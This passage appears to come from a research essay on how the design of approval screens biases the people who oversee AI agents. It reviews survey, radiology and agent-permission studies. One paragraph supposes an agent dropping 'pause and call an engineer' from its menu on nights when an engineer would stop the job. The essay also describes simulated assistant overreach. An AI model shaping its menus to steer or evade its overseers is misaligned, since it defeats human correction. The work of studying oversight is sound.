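One explanation is that people think they have to choose from the list, but Schwarz and Hippler consider this incomplete. They think people treat a questionnaire as a conversation and assume that everything in it is there for a reason, so they use the listed answers to work out what the question means and which replies are appropriate. An "Other" box lets people give a different answer, but it doesn't change how they understand the question or remind them of what is missing.

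Neutral answers show the same pattern. Some people want to take a middle position between two opposing views, but few volunteer one unless it is listed. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, adding a middle answer raised the share who gave it by 10 to 49 percentage points. Similarly, an overseer offered only "retry" and "roll back" might prefer to wait an hour but not ask to.

Overseers have additional reasons to choose from the list. Typing an answer takes longer than pressing a key, and an agent that has just read the error log may seem to have considered all the possibilities. An overseer also has to know what the system can do, whereas a survey respondent only needs to know what they want. Some missing options are still easy to think of. An employee with the engineer's phone number on the wall may well type "call an engineer", but is much less likely to think of "restore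 only the customer table from this morning's copy".

### Missing causes

People can also fail to notice that a list is incomplete even when the questioner tells them it is. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 study in which the same three researchers showed this. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

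Other students saw a diagram with three of the six main branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share into "all other problems". The researchers repeated part of the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
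|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In each case, people put far too little under "other" and too much under the listed causes. When the list left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, students blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% when the list included them.

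Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better. Students who saw the same shortened diagram moved about 16% of the missing branches' share into "other", and the mechanics moved about 41%. The second figure is rough because only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, although they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

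Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. They found that the main one was that causes missing from the diagram don't come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to added to the error, but people's trust that the diagram was reasonably complete accounted for none of it. This suggests that a warning such as "this list may be incomplete" would do little for an overseer, because it addresses their trust in the list but doesn't help them think of the missing items.

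Agents often list causes before they list actions. Suppose the migration agent says the run could have failed because of old records, a mistake in the new rules or a full disk. It doesn't mention that another program might have been changing the database at the same time. An overseer who considers only the three listed causes will overestimate the chance that old records caused the failure, so patching those records will look like a better solution than it is.

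Slovic and colleagues also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. A retry might likewise seem safer if an agent lists only two things that could go wrong than if it lists six.

If the agent's menu lacks option D, the three remaining actions still look like a complete set because they cover going back, pushing ahead and making repairs. An employee could compare them carefully and choose the best one without noticing that all three leave the problem to the agent and one tired person. Careful reading protects people from many order effects, but it doesn't help much here because the missing option isn't on the screen.

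### When people do better without a way out

So far, the evidence suggests that overseers should always be free to leave the list. A large experiment with prediction sets found the opposite.

For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. Each person saw distorted photographs and had to say which of 16 labels, such as clock, bear or truck, fit each one. An AI narrowed the 16 labels to a shorter list. In the strict version, people had to choose from that list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick one of the remaining labels.

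People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the AI's single best guess was right 84.8% of the time. At every useful setting for the list, people in the strict version were more accurate than those in the lenient one.

This result needs explaining, because a strict list guarantees a wrong answer whenever it omits the right one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of system, argues that people who are free to leave a list do well only if they learn when to trust it. In the experiment, people using the lenient version gave fewer right answers when the list omitted the right one than wrong answers when the list included it. The difference in overall accuracy is better evidence, because some of those wrong answers must have come from people who chose the wrong option from the list, which a strict version can't prevent.

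A simple calculation shows when each version should win. Let m be the share of cases in which the list omits the right answer. Let r be the chance that a person who is free to leave finds the right answer in such a case. Let w be the chance that, when the right answer is on the list, a person who would have chosen it leaves for a wrong one instead. Freedom improves accuracy if:

m × r > (1 − m) × w

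Suppose r is 40% and w is 4%. Over 1,000 decisions, the results are:

| | List omits the right answer 5% of the time | List omits it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers gained by leaving | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers lost by leaving | 38 | 30 |
| Net effect of freedom | −18 | +70 |

With these invented values, the two versions tie when the list omits the right answer about 9% of the time. The better the list, the less people gain from being able to choose an answer outside it. That gain also depends on what the overseer knows. In the photograph task, the AI was better than the people, who had no information that it lacked. An employee who knows that the backup server was replaced yesterday is much more likely to correct a bad list.

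Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found that people chose more accurately from shorter lists, provided that the right answer was there and the photograph wasn't too easy. But shorter lists omit the right answer more often, so the best length is a compromise. The researchers used people's answers to search for that length. If someone picks the right answer from a list of six, the researchers assume that person would also have picked it from any shorter version that included it. Each answer therefore gives information about many lengths, which makes the search much faster. A company with many similar decisions could choose the length of its lists this way, as long as it eventually learned which answers were right.

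The experiment never required participants to think of an answer that the designers hadn't listed, a limitation that matters a lot for oversight. Even in the lenient version, every photograph showed one of 16 familiar things, and "Other" led only to the rest of those labels. The study also covered only one task and didn't involve experts in any field, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge.

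### Which decisions suit a closed list

The photograph task had one right answer for each picture, and the researchers could check how often the AI's list contained it. Some questions that agents ask also have one right answer, such as "Which of these backup files is the most recent undamaged one?" The company can verify the answer later and use records of past cases to check how often the agent's list included it. If the list includes the right answer often enough, forcing the overseer to choose from it could prevent more mistakes than it causes.

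The answer to "What should we do about the failed migration?" depends partly on how much the company values clean records compared with a working system in the morning, and past failures can't settle that. The overseer may also think the company should postpone the whole project, which is not among the four options. If the overseer can only pick from the list, a question about what the company wants becomes one about how to finish the migration, and the overseer appears to have agreed to a goal that nobody asked them about.

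It also matters whether the list's author benefits from what is on it. Intropsych describes an advertisement claiming that more doctors recommended Bayer, a brand of aspirin. The doctors had chosen among Nuprin, Tylenol, Tylenol II and Bayer, and the list didn't include a cheap generic aspirin. The result could be misleading even if every doctor answered honestly.

A prediction set protects against ordinary errors because it is based on how often past lists omitted the right answer. That rate becomes unreliable if the list's author starts choosing what to omit. If an agent dropped "pause and call an engineer" on the nights when an engineer would probably stop the job, its menus might still contain the right action on most nights but omit it when the company most needed the overseer to disagree.

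### Should the menu offer "I cannot tell"?

A closed menu usually requires people to choose even if they don't know enough to do so, and surveys show that many will. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, about 30% of people gave an opinion, according to Kalton and Schuman. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer gave one. So at least two-thirds of the opinions came from people who would have admitted to having none if the question had offered that answer. George Bishop got similar results with a law that didn't exist, the "1975 Public Affairs Act".

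The case for putting "I cannot tell" on an approval menu is strong, because without that option, an approval from someone who didn't understand the request looks the same in the logs as one from someone who checked every record.

Letting people say they have no preference may not change which action is most popular. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, screening out people without an opinion had little effect on how the remaining answers divided. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports a similar result from a small experiment that asked 119 people to choose between the two hypothetical patients in each of 15 pairs. About half of them could flip a coin instead, and the patient with more votes was the same in both groups. But when one employee decides whether to approve an action, the company needs to know whether that employee had a reason, even if offering the option wouldn't change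 how a hundred employees divided.

The argument against offering "I cannot tell" is that it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people sometimes answer "don't know" to factual questions because they are unsure of an answer they do know, or don't want to make the effort to work one out. They cite a national survey in which open questions about politics measured knowledge better when interviewers discouraged that reply.

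The wording can also put off people who could have answered. Schwarz and Hippler describe experiments in which people first had to say whether they had an opinion. The more demanding this question sounded, the more they expected difficult questions to follow and doubted that they knew enough. In one of these experiments, everyone who said they had no opinion went on to answer a general question about the issue. Asking "Do you know enough about database checks to decide?" could similarly put off an employee who can see that the retry is too risky. The option "I can't tell from this information" is less likely to, because it attributes the difficulty to the information rather than the employee.

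What happens after the overseer presses the button probably matters as much as its wording. If it wakes an engineer, a lazy overseer could use it to pass on every decision, though at least somebody would look at the problem. If it lets the agent go ahead with its own recommendation, the overseer's uncertainty is treated as approval. Asking the overseer what information is missing would make the button less attractive as a shortcut. The agent might then be able to find that information, such as whether the backup works.

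### Asking before listing

The simplest remedy is to ask an open question first. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a review of Schuman and Presser's book on their experiments, recommends starting with open questions and testing a lot. On an approval screen, the overseer would write a few words about what should happen before seeing the agent's list. The order matters because people who have already seen the list tend to think of what is on it.

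This assumes that people can answer in their own words. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone in a set of American political surveys did. The few who didn't seemed to lack interest in the particular question rather than the ability to answer open questions. Schwarz and Hippler add that people, especially those with less education, are more likely to leave open questions unanswered than closed ones. An employee new to databases might write nothing useful and benefit more from the menu.

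The wording of an open question also affects the answers. For decades, surveys have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and in recent years few people have mentioned global warming or the environment. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found more concern about both with a new version of the question. Likewise, "How should I fix the faulty records?" is an open question but assumes that somebody should fix them tonight, while "What should happen now?" leaves room for stopping.

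Asking openly every time would be slow, so a company could ask once, while designing the menu. Krosnick and Presser say that a closed question like this often works only if its list is comprehensive, and that a large trial of the open version may be needed to find out what belongs on the list. The company could describe 50 past failures to its engineers, without showing them the agent's options, and build the menu from their replies. This would help with common failures but wouldn't make the menu complete. Schuman and Presser built their second list in much the same way, and it still missed 42% of what people said. Krosnick and Presser note that asking the open question may be more practical than doing the necessary testing.

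Another approach is to let people add to the list as they use it. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a system he developed with Karen Levy that repeatedly shows people two ideas and asks which is better. They can pick one, choose "I can't decide", or submit their own idea for others to vote on. In 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used it to collect proposals for a greener city, starting with 25 ideas from its earlier consultations. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 new ideas. Participants had submitted 8 of the 10 highest-scoring ideas.

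The public's ideas weren't necessarily better on average, since there were so many that they could have filled most of the top 10 by number alone. But a closed survey using the office's original list would have missed eight of the ten best-rated proposals, and its results wouldn't have shown that anything was missing.

An approval menu has fewer users and less time, so a typed suggestion can't collect votes before the overseer decides, but it can improve the next menu. If an engineer responds to a failure by typing "restore only the customer table", the company can list that action the next time the same error occurs. In New York, the Mayor's Office had to approve each new idea before others could vote on it. A company would also need someone to approve suggestions, and if it left that to the agent, the agent would again decide what overseers get to consider.

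## Does "approve or reject" tilt people toward approving?

A yes/no prompt probably pushes people toward approving. In survey experiments, the general bias toward "yes" is about 10 percentage points. On an approval screen, the bias also depends on which answer takes more work. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that overseers are careless, because most of what an agent asks for may be harmless.

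### The habit of saying yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes or agree whatever the question says. Krosnick and Presser give the example of someone who agrees that individuals are mainly to blame for crime, and also agrees that social conditions are mainly to blame. They summarize three sets of studies that measured it:

| Comparison | Studies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a statement, or disagreeing with its opposite | 10 | 52% and 42% |
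| Agreeing with both a statement and its opposite, or disagreeing with both | 7 | 22% and 10% |
| Agreeing with a statement, or choosing the same view from a pair | 8 | 14% more agreed |

If everyone answered by content alone, the share who agree with a statement would equal the share who disagree with its opposite. Here the two shares differ by 10 points, the gap we would expect if 10% of people agreed with any statement. Careless mistakes should make people agree with both statements about as often as they disagree with both. Agreeing with both was 12 points more common, which is also a sign of bias.

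People favor "agree" even when they haven't heard the statement. In some experiments, they had to guess which answers a researcher had in mind without hearing the statements, and they guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". The bias also appears with yes/no questions. People answer factual ones correctly more often when the right answer is yes. An agent's request often contains a factual question of this kind, such as whether it is safe to switch off the checks, and the overseer's job is to catch the cases where the answer is no.

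People might acquiesce to be polite, to defer to someone of higher status, or to save effort by settling for a good-enough answer (satisficing). Krosnick and Presser find that satisficing fits all the evidence, since acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult and when people are tired from answering many. Politeness probably matters less with software, but deference could still matter if the overseer thinks the agent understands the database better than they do.

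A 10-point bias toward approving is harmful mainly because it lets more bad requests through. Suppose overseers who judge requests by their content approve 95% of good ones and 20% of bad ones, but one overseer in ten approves everything. The approval rate then rises from 95% to 95.5% for good requests and from 20% to 28% for bad ones. If 3% of requests are bad, the overall approval rate rises by less than one point, so a company watching that rate would hardly notice.

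Krosnick and Presser recommend replacing yes/no questions with questions that name the competing answers. They found no evidence on whether easier questions or better-motivated people would solve the problem, but several studies had found that people give more reliable and valid answers when they choose between stated views. The migration agent could replace "Retry with checks off?" with "Should I retry with checks off or roll back?"

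Naming the alternatives also makes a refusal more informative. Krosnick and Presser point out that someone may disagree with "I am usually pretty calm" because they are always calm or because they never are. An overseer who answers "no" to "Retry with checks off?" might likewise want a more cautious option or a bolder one.

Naming two options can also bias the overseer, because the order in which they appear can influence the choice. The agent still picks the alternative, too. For example, "Should I retry with checks off or delete the faulty records?" steers the overseer toward the retry by making deletion the only alternative.

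### Approving several actions at once

An agent with several actions ready can list them with a checkbox next to each, or require a separate yes or no for each. Survey researchers long treated these formats as interchangeable, using checkboxes in paper and web surveys and yes/no questions by telephone.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the two formats 16 times, using about 4,300 questionnaires from students at Washington State University. Students selected an average of 4.1 options with checkboxes and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each. The lists averaged 12 or 13 options, so each option was, on average, about seven percentage points more likely to be selected in the yes-or-no format. In the web surveys, students also took about two and a half times as long with that format, which seems too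 long to be explained by the extra clicks alone.

Students who hurried through the checkboxes marked 3.7 options on average, compared with 5.6 for those who took longer than average. On eight of ten questions that appeared in both orders, the hurried students were also significantly more likely to mark options in the first three places than in the last three.

Pew Research Center (2019) ran a similar experiment with 4,581 American adults. People chose items 7.3 points more often with yes/no questions than with checkboxes, according to MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*. Pew concluded in *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* that the yes/no answers were also more accurate. The political science site Good Authority notes that checkboxes made people's experiences of crime look less common than they were.

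The gap varies a lot. In its own surveys, MeasuringU found almost no gap when the yes/no answers were in a grid, and 3.1 points when each item was a separate question. It puts the average gap at 24 points in the online part of a study by Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*.

For a batch of actions, the direction of the bias depends on what a tick means. Overseers who hurry will approve too few actions if a tick means "approve", leaving some useful work undone, and will stop too few if a tick means "stop". Based on the averages Smyth and colleagues found, overseers would tick about 18% fewer actions than if they had to decide on each one. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from questions about campus life.

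An empty box is also ambiguous. Smyth and colleagues note that it can mean that the option doesn't apply, that the person is undecided, or that they overlooked it. If overseers mark only the actions they want to stop, the agent will carry out any they overlook. In the eleven-step migration plan, they are more likely to overlook the tenth step than the second.

Asking for a yes or no on every action could reintroduce acquiescence. Smyth and colleagues tested for this by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have drawn people away from "yes", but it didn't. For one question, it drew them mostly from "no". This is reassuring about undecided people, but less so about people who say yes without considering the question, because they would have little reason to switch to "neutral".

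### When rejecting takes more work

Approving usually takes one keystroke, but rejecting often leads to a follow-up, such as a request to explain what the agent should do instead. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only one of the two answers creates extra work.

Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, although the researchers had chosen the figures to control the errors. Half could simply mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Everyone saw ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

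The extra work of entering corrections made people more reluctant to object. They flagged fewer figures, so they missed more of the errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but a regression that adjusted for personal characteristics found no difference in accuracy.

The earlier calculation about the migration can reproduce this pattern. In it, p is the employee's estimate of the risk that a retry does serious damage, S is the cost of a needless rollback, and R is the cost of a damaging retry. Now suppose that rejecting the retry means rolling back, and that it takes the employee extra effort e. This adds e to the expected cost of rejecting, so the employee approves if:

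p ≤ (S + e) / (S + R)

With S = 1 and R = 4, the highest risk that the employee accepts is 20% if rejecting takes no extra effort, 30% if e is 0.5, and 40% if e is 1. A higher limit means fewer needless rejections and more missed dangers, as in the experiment. An effort of 1 raises the limit more here than a penalty of 1 for wrongly going against the agent's advice, which raised it to 33%. This is because the employee makes the effort every time they reject, but incurs the penalty only when the rejection was a mistake.

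As with preselection, the company could be worse off even though its overseers are right slightly more often, because they may also make the more harmful kind of mistake more often.

Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The errors people missed support the last explanation. They caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so early mistakes apparently didn't make people more careful.

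Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. People who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, but fewer than half of the participants took it. They also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so skeptical people may have done better for some other reason.

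To remove the effect of the extra work, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones the first group flags. On an approval screen, that would mean letting the overseer stop the retry with one key and letting an engineer decide what to do instead.

### When both answers need a reason

Extra work can have a different effect when both answers require the same amount. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers had designed four to be flawed; for example, one cited a made-up or misapplied theory, and another recommended irrelevant data. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a short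 reason for each decision.

| | Rejected flawed suggestions | Rejected sound suggestions | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 35% | 19% | 31% |
| Reason required | 59% | 14% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons rejected many more of the flawed suggestions and no more of the sound ones. If they had simply become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of both. The difference in how many students accepted all eight suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

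Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion made little difference by itself. In a third group, students could accept the whole batch at once, and 32% did, almost the same share as among students who had to decide on each suggestion without giving a reason. A software error prevented students in the third group who wanted only some of the suggestions from picking more than one, but it didn't affect their initial choice between all, some and none.

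Tao and colleagues conclude that having to give a reason helps, and that extra clicks alone don't. But they acknowledge that the extra time spent writing reasons could also explain the improvement. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Being asked for a reason may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad.

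Many of the reasons students gave were poor. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments like "it's reasonable", and only 14 of those who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory mentioned a factual problem. Others rejected it because it didn't fit their argument. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than in normal use. An overseer who sees one bad request in a hundred might soon start typing "looks fine" for every request.

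### Setting rules in advance

If people approve too readily when an agent asks, they might do better by deciding what to allow before it starts. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering invitations and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. For example, the assistant might try to read the person's bank transactions or buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

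One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group decided only on the actions an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Asked every time | AI reviewer | Own rules |
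|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to decide every time. They also blocked less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

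People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions later, in ordinary prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Yan notes that "ask" can look like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never", although it doesn't block anything.

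It's less clear why rule-writers approved more when asked. Some of the difference comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts for that category, so those who answered them were more permissive. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since that figure includes all seven actions for everyone. Perhaps setting up a precaution made people feel safer about approving, but Yan's experiment didn't test this.

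Yan later added people to the rules group without assigning them at random. Among the people Yan did randomly assign, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. Nobody faced real consequences. Overreach also isn't always harmful. For example, 88% of the people who had to decide every time let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many travelers would appreciate.

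### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figure in August to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. It argued that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

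If most requests are harmless, careful overseers will approve nearly all of them too. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. All three of these invented overseers approve 97%:

| Overseer | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 10 | 20 |
| Catches half of them | 5 | 25 |
| Catches none | 0 | 30 |

A 97% approval rate proves that overseers are failing only if more than 3% of requests deserve rejection. If overseers should reject a share h of requests but reject only a smaller share r, they wrongly approve at least h − r of all requests. To tell the three overseers apart, a company needs requests with known right answers, like the dangerous command that most of Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers approved in a controlled test.

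Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Harmful actions do get past human approval, but these percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to a type of approval.

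Many users have stopped answering some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It also found that 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

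"Don't ask again" makes the difference in effort larger. It takes about as much work as approving once, and it saves the user from every similar prompt later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Codex prompt that asks permission to change one word in one file. One of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again" for the command that makes the edit, so a user who considers one harmless edit can approve many others unseen.

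Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being able to, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. People seldom report approvals that turned out fine, so the counts don't measure how often approval fails. But some people approved harmful commands because the prompt looked routine, and more careful reading might not have prevented that.

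Such rules also make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. Rules for routine commands should leave a riskier mix of requests, which ought to lower the approval rate. They also lower it by removing many prompts for people who would have approved everything. If so, 97% is high for the remaining requests, though Anthropic's figures don't show how risky those were.

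Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. A general habit of saying yes can't explain that difference. People may think harder when they see a whole plan, but plans also differ from commands in content. A request to list the files in a folder has one sensible answer, whereas a plan includes choices about what the user wants. A user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach.

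A plan is also easier to reject than a command, because a plan comes before the work starts, whereas rejecting a command can leave a job half finished. Users may also see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day but far fewer plans, and people who ask for a plan presumably intend to read it.

An overseer who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily found the dangerous step either. They might reject the eleven-step migration plan because it would take too long, then approve a faster version that still switches off the checks at step six. To find out how much the format matters, a company would need to run a split-ballot experiment that presents the same action to some overseers as a permission prompt and to others as a step in a plan.

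## Which reviewers resist these effects?

Experts resist wrong AI suggestions better than beginners do, but in most experiments they still follow many of them. There is little evidence on whether motivation helps, and practice at answering prompts seems to make people less careful. In a large test by Anthropic, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But AI models choosing from a list are often easier to sway than people.

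### Experts

Knowing a field doesn't guarantee resistance to these effects. Adding a second drug to the options changed what doctors prescribed, and experienced mechanics mostly failed to allow for branches missing from a fault tree. The best evidence on experts and AI comes from radiology, where researchers can mix wrong suggestions with right ones and compare the radiologists' answers with a known diagnosis.

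Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. They vary whether the AI's advice is right, not how the screen presents it, so they are more relevant to the "(Recommended)" label than to the order or grouping of options.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

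| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms.

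Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been harder to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) asked 10 readers from Britain's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in those cases when using the AI.

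False alarms did not have this effect. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise AI makers to focus on avoiding misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. However, the sample was small, and the AI was wrong in nearly half the cases, far more than in normal use.

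*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that very experienced readers resisted the AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without the AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

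Experts may resist false alarms better than misses because an alarm points to a particular spot they can examine and dismiss, while a miss gives them nothing to examine. In the failed database migration, an agent that recommends "retry with checks off" without mentioning the faulty records resembles an AI that has missed a cancer. If these small studies are a good guide, a database engineer's experience would help more when an agent warns too much than when it warns too little.

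Experts can also abandon a correct judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

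AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice 36% of the time when they saw it before reading the images. When they read the images first and reached a correct impression, they still switched to the AI's wrong answer 34% of the time. Both rates fell by about half when the AI explained its advice.

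### When the form of the advice changes

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closer to testing a format effect among experts. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases to diagnose in their own words. Some worked without AI. The rest received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

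| Form of advice | How often the AI's first diagnosis was right | How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists gave the AI's wrong first answer at least twice as often when it headed a list as when it stood alone, though the exact rates depended on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong. The list could have helped in 3 of the 20 cases, where it included the right diagnosis but not in first place. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five possibilities made the list look complete, so radiologists thought less about what it left out.

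Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. A list improved it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The pattern was similar for general and specialized radiologists, and across experience levels.

But changing the form of the advice also changed its content. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and the mistakes at the top of its lists may have been more believable. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The experiment is good evidence that a list can mislead specialists, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the format itself.

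### Motivated reviewers

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier research arose because participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks that fit their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly.

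Those experts probably cared more about the task, but they also knew more about it, so the comparison can't separate motivation from expertise. Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions still misled them. But no patient depended on their answers, so they might have been more careful in a clinic.

Studies that looked at motivation more directly found little benefit. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, although people skeptical of AI caught more errors. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shopping experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues. People who enjoyed effortful thinking less were only slightly more likely to keep a preselected product.

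Motivation can also push toward approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Under time pressure, wrong advice didn't overturn their correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger. An employee who badly wants the customer database working by morning is highly motivated to approve "retry with checks off", the option that appears to offer that.

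### Practice and habituation

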